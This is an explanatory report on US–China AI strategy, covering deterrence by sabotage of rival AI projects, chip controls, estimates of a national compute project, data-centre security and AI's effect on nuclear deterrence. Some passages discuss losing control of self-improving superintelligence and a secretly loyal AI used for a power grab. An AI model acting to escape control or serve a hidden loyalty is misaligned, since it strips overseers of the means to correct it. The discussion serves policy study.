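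A government that accepted all this would have to spend years and hundreds of billions of dollars on a project it expected to lose, so the Center for AI Safety thinks the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter it. For this to work, the government has to believe that its rival would notice the project, could disable it and would dare to do so. It also has to believe that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back, or it gains nothing by holding back. Critics have since disputed several of these assumptions.

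### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM partly as a fact and partly as a policy, calling it "today's default condition". *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, says only that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. In the podcast that Frazier and colleagues released, Hendrycks was more cautious still, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China talked about AI in this way.

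These statements are compatible if the default refers to the vulnerability of AI projects. American companies were already easy to spy on and their data centres easy to damage, but no government had announced that it would exploit this to stop an attempt to build superintelligence. Hendrycks expected such threats once more leaders accepted what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", the view that AI will become extremely powerful within the decade. Until then, a state could start a project without expecting an attack, so the vulnerability would not deter it.

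The threat of sabotage is easily confused with sabotage itself. The Alignment Forum post predicts that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", and the newsletter predicts that they would "threaten or employ" sabotage. If deterrence works, nobody starts a project and there is nothing to sabotage. The prediction that China would attack is a good argument against a Manhattan Project, but an attack would mean that deterrence had failed.

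The paper recommends that the United States prepare to disable other countries' AGI projects and accept that they can disable its own, so that the outcome is not left to chance.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The authors take their model from the Cold War. A country with a good missile defence might have felt safe enough to strike first, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding that nobody will fortify their largest data centres. The authors add several other measures:

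| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Agree not to fortify data centres | Keeps every project vulnerable, and prevents rumours of a protected one from provoking an attack |
| Explain the escalation ladder to rivals in advance | Makes it less likely that a rival mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a war |
| Develop better cyberattacks against AI projects | Gives leaders an alternative to bombing |
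| Build large data centres far from cities | Keeps civilians out of an attack |
| Open data centres to inspection | Helps rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services |
| Stop the smuggling of AI chips | Keeps powerful AI projects in the hands of governments that respond to threats |
| Create joint off-switches | Lets several states stop a dangerous project together |

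The distance between data centres and cities would matter even if nobody fired a missile. Hendrycks expects a saboteur to attack the power plant next to a data centre, and if that plant also supplies a city, the attack would affect everyone who lives there. He said Cold War planners had come to prefer aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities, and he wanted data centres to be similarly separate from the population.

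Inspection has a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. But a human inspector in an AI company might learn its trade secrets, so the authors suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the company was keeping to the agreed limits. They call this speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system. Without inspections, a government would have to rely on espionage to tell whether a data centre was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

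*Superintelligence Strategy* disagrees with Aschenbrenner on secrecy, though both hold that China can easily get into American AI companies. Aschenbrenner wants the government to lock the companies down. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not consider this realistic, because the companies would have to dismiss their Chinese staff or put everyone through security clearance, and would lose much of their workforce. He also thought that very strong secrecy would make the situation less stable, since each side would know less about what the other was doing. The paper therefore recommends security that can stop well-financed terrorists, and does not ask companies to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states.

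This openness creates a risk of theft. If China can see into an American laboratory well enough to sabotage a model, it may also be able to copy the model. It might then prefer to let the Americans finish the work, particularly if it worried more about falling behind than about losing control of AI.

### From discovery to settlement or strike

Suppose that the United States has built a large complex in the desert and begun to train a model that is meant to automate AI research. Chinese satellites have photographed the site, and Chinese spies have read messages that suggest its purpose. The two governments would then face a series of decisions:

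1. China decides whether the project is a threat. The same chips could serve ordinary customers, and the messages might exaggerate what the model will do. China asks to inspect the site.
2. The United States decides whether to let inspectors in. If it does, and they find a commercial service, the crisis is over. If they find an attempt to automate AI research, the two sides can negotiate limits before anyone has damaged anything. If the United States refuses, perhaps only to protect trade secrets, China is likely to assume the worst.
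3. China decides whether to warn the United States or sabotage the run quietly. A warning gives American leaders a chance to stop, and also time to improve their defences. Quiet sabotage might delay the project by months. Training runs are unpredictable, so the engineers might blame an ordinary fault and start again.
4. The United States decides whether to stop, continue or move the work somewhere safer. If it moves the work, China may conclude that it has little time left to act.
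5. China decides whether to attack openly, for example by cutting off the complex's electricity with a cyberattack. American leaders would now know that China was serious, but they would also be under public pressure to respond.
6. The United States decides how to respond. It could sabotage a Chinese AI project in return, retaliate outside AI or offer talks. If it threatened nuclear retaliation, as Aschenbrenner thinks it probably would have to, China's next choice would become far more dangerous.
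7. The two governments settle, or China decides whether to strike. A settlement might limit automated AI research in both countries and allow regular inspections. If the United States rebuilt and refused to talk, China would have to choose between a missile attack on the complex and a future in which America might have superintelligence.

Proponents of deterrence would like American leaders to foresee these steps and never start the run. If it does start, settling early is easier than settling late, because neither government has yet suffered an attack that it has to answer. The quiet sabotage in the third step shows a difficulty with their advice. They value cyberattacks that leave few traces because the victim is less likely to retaliate, but a victim who never realises it was attacked has no reason to abandon the project.

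Both governments might also have to make all seven decisions within a year, if superintelligence could follow automated AI research that quickly, as Aschenbrenner expects. Agreeing on inspections beforehand would put them in a much better position. China could also be the one building superintelligence and the United States the one threatening sabotage, and the authors want American spies and hackers to be ready for that.

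Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth from ordinary AI will make governments more willing to cooperate, and that several countries could then supervise a slow intelligence explosion together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. They agree with Aschenbrenner that people should eventually build superintelligence, but disagree about whether one country should build it first and how fast development should go.

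### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Threats of sabotage do little to deter terrorists, who have no large AI projects to lose. The second part of the strategy is therefore nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and dangerous models away from them. Governments would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Analyses cited in support of this approach found a correlation of more than 95 percent between computing power and a model's performance on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them.

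Under their proposal, a company that sells advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would check that the chips were still where the records said they were, and tamper-evident cameras could watch them between visits. These checks would help catch, for example, a buyer in Singapore who obtained chips legally and then secretly sent them to China. Developers would also protect the weights of dangerous models, check the identity of customers who wanted help with hazardous biology, and block requests for help with weapons.

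These controls are not expected to work forever. They are meant to give governments time to prepare, for instance by making critical infrastructure harder to attack and stockpiling protective equipment. The controls also support deterrence, because a standoff among a few cautious governments would not last long if a reckless group could assemble its own large AI project.

### Whether competition fits with deterrence

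The third part of the strategy is for the United States to stay strong while the standoff lasts. It would make its own drones, because many countries depend on Chinese parts. It would build AI into military command and cyber operations, with people approving the most serious attacks. It would also make advanced chips at home and admit more foreign scientists, since 60 percent of the non-citizens with AI doctorates in one American survey reported serious immigration problems. Other proposals deal with the legal duties of AI agents and the political effects of mass unemployment.

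Hendrycks defended the combination in the podcast by saying that the United States and the Soviet Union continued to compete after both had nuclear weapons, but neither was still trying to gain a nuclear monopoly. He thought that the United States and China could likewise compete in robotics, drones and chips without racing to superintelligence. His argument is reasonable for most of the list. Neither a better drone factory nor laws about AI agents threaten China's nuclear deterrent. More foreign scientists might even help, because an open research community is easier for other countries to observe.

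Making more chips fits much less well with deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls computing power the dominant factor in AI performance, so a country that makes more chips for its economy is also better prepared for a sudden bid for superintelligence. The paper compares chips to uranium, and enriching more uranium does not usually reassure a country's rivals. It also supports export controls as a way for the United States to secure its own chip supply, which would leave China further behind. China would then have more to fear from a sudden American bid, and the United States would be more tempted to make one.

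China would have less to gain from invading Taiwan if American factories could replace the island's supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, so an invasion could reverse the West's lead in AI. According to the paper, many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance that China will invade within a decade.

Better cyber weapons can also either strengthen or weaken deterrence. Each side needs to be able to disable the other's projects, but if one side becomes much better at both attack and defence, only the other remains vulnerable. The proposed answer to most of these problems is inspection, which could show that a country was using its growing stock of chips for ordinary work. As the United States competes more successfully in chips and cyber operations, deterrence depends more on inspections that do not yet exist.

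### Wang's later warning

Wang has been on several sides of this question. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he discussed what it would mean to win or lose the race and the case for a "Manhattan project for data". The next year he signed a paper against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Three months later he joined Meta, which was trying to build superintelligence. Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* reported that Meta had invested $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI, and put him in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that he would do what it took "for Meta to lead the way".

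Meta is a company, and the paper was mainly about states that seek a monopoly on power. But it also said that a state could expect to lose its AI project if any rival saw the project as an unacceptable risk. A Chinese planner would care more about what Meta's models could do for the United States than about who owned them.

On November 22, 2026, Wang published a long post on X titled "Superintelligence is arriving". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reported that the community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, had confirmed the result. But Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, wrote that mathematicians were still examining it.

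Wang concluded that models were already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field but lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he also expected models to automate AI research, which he called "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because a computer can check a formal proof at once, while AI researchers have to test many of their ideas in slow and expensive experiments. Wang himself lists experimentation as one of the gaps.

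Wang's fear of losing control is consistent with the 2025 paper. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine that people could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But his remedy had changed. The paper relied on governments' fear of each other, and Hendrycks had said in the podcast that he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily. Wang now asked the industry to depart from its "default path".

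In a second post the next day, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that the path was "not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had signed a safety accord with its competitors. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* described the accord as a voluntary commitment to internal and external reviews. Wang added that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers and much less for AI that improves itself. This resembles the paper's distinction between ordinary services and destabilising projects. A rival government would still want to check how Meta was using its chips, which is the purpose of the inspections in the paper.

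The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, agreed with most of Wang's warning but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international agreement with China. Wang and his co-authors had rejected that idea in 2025 because they thought that, without inspections or the threat of force, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on.

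## Estimates of what a national project could build and win

Supporters of a national project and supporters of deterrence both assume that a concentrated American effort could pull well ahead of its rivals, and both take seriously the idea that the winner could defeat a nuclear power. The first claim is easier to test because most of what a project would need, such as chips and power plants, already has a price and a delivery date.

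### How large a training run the government could assemble

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that a national project could complete a run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. This would be about 10,000 times as large as the run that produced GPT-4, and 500 times as large as the biggest run known when they wrote, which produced xAI's Grok 3. In their scenario, the US government starts a project that brings the companies' AI chips under one organisation and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed the project would have the money and political support it needed, and looked for physical limits.

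The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year, or about $122 billion at today's GDP. NASA took 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo, or about $244 billion. In their first calculation, Berg and Ho assume spending at the Apollo rate for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. They start from Nvidia's H100 chip, which delivers about 22 billion operations a second per dollar, and assume this figure improves by 30 percent a year. The finished cluster then trains one model for 100 days. The chips run at 40 percent of their full speed on average, and less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. The training run would use 1.2×10²⁹ operations in total.

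The second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers. By the end of 2027, the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for 3×10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Spending on this path averages about $230 billion a year, almost the same share of the economy as the Apollo budget. Companies were already on course to spend this much, so a national project would contribute mainly by pooling the chips.

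The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch had earlier found that a power plant of over 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the project could avoid the wait, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They estimate that enough gas capacity would cost about $8 billion, so the government could afford to pay extra to get it sooner. It could also invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, or requisition electricity from existing plants near a large site. At Abilene, Texas, the requisition would take about 2 percent of the state's generating capacity.

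Private spending has since passed the assumed budget. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77 percent more than the year before. That $725 billion is about three times the Apollo-sized budget, although it includes sites abroad and equipment other than AI chips. But no single site has enough power. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first in September at about 946 megawatts, and the imagined project would need nearly eight times as much in one place. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would use around 10 gigawatts by December 2027, but that is the company's total consumption.

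Berg and Ho analysed a single site because it is the hardest case for the electricity supply. A project could instead spread the run over several sites. Intelligence specialists have warned, however, that the communication links between campuses in different states would be too vulnerable to spies and saboteurs. Spreading the run would therefore ease the power problem but weaken security, which is one of the main reasons for having a government project.

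Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that campuses planned for 2030 would support training runs of between 10²⁸ and 3×10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could bring training on this scale forward by about two years. Simply pooling the existing chips would multiply the largest developer's computing power by four or five and gain about a year. But the chips can be pooled only once, and afterwards the project's computing power would grow no faster than the chip supply. If computing power and better algorithms contribute equally to progress, as Aschenbrenner assumes, two extra years of computing power are worth about one year of overall progress. That would roughly double a one-year lead if China did not pool its own chips in response.

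To get 27 million chips, the government would also have to take most of them from companies that use them for something else. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Berg and Ho do not estimate the harm from diverting these chips.

Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project and cut off its supply of chips at the same time. Very large runs also require smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available. They think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would not necessarily produce AGI, because the estimate measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do.

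### What the Gladstone study learned about security and control

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI spent 12 months on *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, data centre builders, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading AI companies.

In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with some of the former soldiers. One of them judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of such a facility. The head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year, during which a $2 billion investment would be out of use. Protection against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would be harder to fix. Most electrical substations contain Chinese parts that could hide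 a means of sabotage, and one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers and keep running when the server is off. Moving this manufacturing to the United States or its allies would take years.

The Harrises also argue that a project cannot protect its models from theft unless it protects its buildings from attack. If a saboteur destroyed the one secure data centre, the project would have to either stop or move somewhere less secure, where a thief could copy the model. They credit Dan Hendrycks with pointing out an exception. If both countries only want to prevent each other from reaching superintelligence, neither has to resume work quickly, and an existing model is fairly easy to store securely.

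Several teams told the Harrises provisionally that nobody could bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard, so the project would need a new one. This is a serious problem if the government acts late and suddenly, as Aschenbrenner expects. The Harrises also doubt that Congress would fund the project before a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, and they think it would be too late to build securely after that. The project Congress is most likely to approve would therefore be vulnerable to Chinese theft.

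Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. Most of the energy and security specialists, including some in government, thought that officials should not run it day to day, because AI develops too fast for them. The Harrises suggest that the Department of Energy supervise a partnership with the companies and concentrate on security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Private investors would pay for most of the rest and receive part of the profits. Large cloud companies expected to invest $300 billion in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary spending. The $725 billion planned for 2026 would equal about 45 percent of the same budget.

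The Harrises borrow ideas about oversight from the rules for nuclear weapons. People responsible for strategy, security and control would each have to approve a dangerous training run, and nobody could use a model alone once it became very persuasive. But unlike a nuclear officer, who chooses among a few actions, the operator of a superintelligence could ask it for anything, and the Harrises leave open how to check those instructions. They also discussed the risk of losing control of a superintelligence with 12 current or former researchers at leading companies, and typical estimates of the probability ranged from 10 to 80 percent.

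The Harrises' most consequential recommendation is that the project attack its rivals from the start. The operatives they interviewed thought defence alone would fail and the United States would have to actively delay China's work. The Harrises accept that this could lead to escalation, but they expect superintelligence to provoke retaliation anyway. If they are right, China would have reason to fear the project well before it built a superweapon, because the project would start harming China's AI industry immediately.

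Interviews are a good way to find weaknesses that engineers have overlooked, but they are weak evidence of how common those weaknesses are or what China has done with them. The Harrises understandably blacked out the details of the cheap attack, and nobody carried it out. Their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory relies partly on public cases of espionage and partly on anonymous sources.

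Insiders interviewed for the study said that in February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that AI's share of its own merged code had been in the low single digits before that month. The insiders may have worked elsewhere or counted differently, but the study doesn't name the laboratory or explain how they counted. The findings also depend on who was interviewed. None of the national security professionals took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, which is good evidence of opinion in their profession but weak evidence that cooperation would fail.

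### Whether one project would be better than several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged project with several independent ones. Competition gives American companies one reason to neglect safety, and a merger would end that competition. But regulation could also restrain it, and competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

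The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled chips would speed up American work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan. Forethought shares Deogin's doubt that a government racing to beat China would use a larger lead to pause for safety.

Forethought is similarly unsure about security. A single organisation would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best specialists, but it would be a more attractive target, so foreign agencies would attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Its models would probably be harder for terrorists and weaker states to steal, but perhaps not for China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive.

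A merger would more clearly concentrate power at home. Today, if a company secretly trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, experts at a competitor might notice and would have a reason to say so. A single project would have no such competitor. It would also have closer ties to the president and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. A small group might then use the AI to seize permanent control. Congress could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but Forethought doubts that these rules would survive once the project had become very powerful. Competition is more durable because a company that stops selling good products loses its income whether or not anyone enforces a rule.

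Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good. This depends on a judgement that misaligned AI is less than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who accepted the higher estimates in the Gladstone study might reasonably prefer a single project if it made AI safer. Forethought says it could also be wrong in other ways, for example if the government could secure one project but not several.

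Forethought also disputes that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government can also get involved through contracts. Forethought thinks a project's design matters more than the number of projects, and suggests intermediate arrangements. A central project could train and test the basic models, then let private companies adapt and sell them, or several companies could continue but need a public body's approval for each large increase in capability. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a collaboration between governments, but Forethought released the series largely as work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

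### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

If superintelligence could not overcome nuclear weapons, much less would depend on how America organises its project. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article whether AI could remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after a first strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, they described three ways to do it: destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the communications that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop the missiles in flight.

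*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that an AI leader might be able to overcome nuclear deterrence by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's view, deterrence has lasted because overcoming it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. He expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford several enormous weapons programmes at once, while its rival would still face the old costs.

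Submarines are the hardest target. Winter-Levy explained that seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that search for wakes on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers that reach about 200 metres down, but he says that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. Either method would locate a submarine only briefly, and underwater drones would then have to follow it.

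A navy can hide its submarines by jamming enemy sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own forces can remove an enemy's sensors and drones. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Winter-Levy also noted that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. A temporary breakthrough is therefore possible, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

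Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Lalwani said these launchers move often and can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Pimpale thinks the radar satellites built to find submarines could find the trucks too, and a truck is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. Roads are easier to watch than the deep ocean, but an attacker whose satellite spots a truck entering a tunnel still has to establish that it carries a real missile and that it has not left by another exit, and has to do this for every truck at once.

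An attacker with a good missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few it missed. The obstacle to such a defence is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always add more. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the side with the interceptors would have the advantage. It could then keep tens of thousands of them in orbit, as in the American Brilliant Pebbles plan of the 1980s, which the government abandoned because of its cost.

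This example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, while Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be difficult. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all this work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. Pimpale notes that a device for measuring a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That is a good reason to expect cheaper electronics, but he assumes no progress in robotics, so people would still have to weld,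 assemble and launch the hardware.

Under a policy of launch on warning, a country retaliates as soon as its sensors report an attack. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably could not simply hack into the warning system, but could shorten the time available to respond by firing missiles from submarines on low paths, so that they cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which he believes could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral taboo against one.

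The attacker has to solve all these problems and finish building the equipment before its lead runs out. If the rival's AI is a year or two behind, the rival will get the same cheap engineering a year or two later, and it can use the time in between to build decoys and more submarines. James Fearon doubts the prospect of a strategic monopoly because of such countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues cite his chapter in a 2025 RAND volume, *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*. Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow for methods that nobody has imagined, and Lalwani said that a very fast intelligence explosion could change the conclusion. Without such an explosion, the lead Aschenbrenner hopes for looks too short to overcome a major nuclear power.

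### What a partial advantage would be worth

A country that led in AI but could not prevent nuclear retaliation would still gain a great deal, probably including a richer economy, stronger conventional forces and better cyber weapons. Winter-Levy compared its position to that of the United States in relation to Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and its conventional forces are far superior, but the United States has limited influence over matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Following the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he said that the outcome of disputes between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is more willing to run risks.

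On this view, the United States could use its lead to win markets, allies and perhaps a conventional war far from China, but it could not safely threaten the Communist Party's survival or China's territory. A confrontation over Taiwan would be especially dangerous, because China regards the island as its own and might take greater risks over it than the United States would.

A partial advantage weakens the argument for a crash project, because coming second would be a serious loss but not a permanent defeat. It also weakens China's reason to sabotage the project, since a state is more likely to risk war to prevent its own destruction than to prevent a rival from becoming richer. MAIM's threat of sabotage would then be less credible, but also less necessary.

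### How a mistaken belief could still cause a crisis

Even so, Pimpale expects governments that fear losing their deterrent to react long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. They would build more nuclear weapons, attack satellites and chip supplies, and rely more on launch-on-warning policies. These measures make accidental war more likely, since a president with a few minutes to decide may mistake a false alarm for an attack. According to the introduction to the interview by Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly warn that AI could shorten response times and encourage riskier nuclear policies even if deterrence survives.

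This fear could develop without a government project. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as part of American state power, although a private company had built it. China might therefore react to work at OpenAI or Meta much as it would to work at a government laboratory.

The leading country could also be mistaken. Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody could test the report without starting a war. A president who trusted the system might take risks in a crisis that he would otherwise avoid. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. Both sides could then expect to win, so neither would have much reason to back down.

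### Whether the United States could promise restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could reduce these fears while continuing to develop powerful AI. The outcome rivals fear most is what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But China might attack if it merely believed the advantage was possible, so Patell and Guest look for ways to make a promise of restraint credible.

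A government can make its promise more credible by ensuring that it would lose something by breaking it. For instance, it might make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest point out that the loss has to be larger than what even an aggressive government would gain from dominating its rivals. Otherwise an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Damage to a country's reputation may be enough to enforce ordinary promises, but the gain from a decisive advantage could be enormous, and other countries might have no later opportunity to punish the United States.

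They identify two further difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a cost that matters now may not matter later. A trillion-dollar penalty would worry today's government but might seem small if AI had made the economy many times larger. The "type shift problem" is that a government's intentions and leaders can change. China might believe that the current president means no harm but still fear the next one, or fear that the same president would become more aggressive once domination was easy.

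Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible whatever a later president wanted. Some of the most effective ones depend on technology that does not yet exist. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. A rival would still have to trust that the United States had not secretly trained another system without those rules.

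Promises are more likely to work while rivals remain uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use one against China. If China gave the first a 50% chance of being true, and each of the others a 50% chance given those before it, it would put the danger at one in eight. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to keep it from attacking. China might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to last until then. This is a reason to offer reassurance early. Aschenbrenner would have the United States make its offer late, when China could no longer doubt American capabilities and would have to rely entirely on American intentions.

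## Game-theoretic models of racing and restraint

Whether restraint is wise for the United States depends on what China will do, and China's choice depends on the United States in the same way. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A modeller lists the players, their options and the value each player puts on every outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own. These models can show which beliefs would make racing a sensible choice, but they cannot forecast what governments will do, because nobody can measure how much a government values superintelligence.

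### Why a close race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

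Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value of a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are. Teams that do not care who wins value it at 1, and fully hostile teams value it at 0, the same as a disaster. When capability ranges from 0 to 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
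|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, fully hostile | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, half as hostile | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, fully hostile | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Rivalry raises the risk because a hostile team will accept more danger to keep its rival from winning. Knowing its own capability can also make a team less careful. Cutting precautions makes a team's own victory more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak would rarely have won, so it gives up little by being careless. Two fully hostile teams both choose a safety level of 0.75 when they know nothing about capabilities. Once each team knows its own capability, only a team with the highest possible capability is still that careful.

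When every team knows everyone's capability, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. A fully hostile rival will overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, because the rival prefers a small chance of success to letting the leader succeed. The leader therefore has to lower its level to 0.3, at which point the rival could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would gain the rival nothing. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a country needs a comfortable lead to be careful.

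The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so they use what they learn only to compete. The results therefore do not necessarily count against the inspections that supporters of deterrence want. An inspector could confirm that a country was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how capable its researchers were.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether states should race at all. They grant two assumptions that they think an advocate of racing must make. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no competitor.

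Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, most immediately because it could lead to war. Like Deogin, they think that China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, and that the project would be too large to hide. They add that China might choose cyberattacks or a limited strike that it hoped to contain. China might hold back if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. They cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

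The United States faces a risk whether or not Chinese espionage succeeds. If spies can copy the work, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

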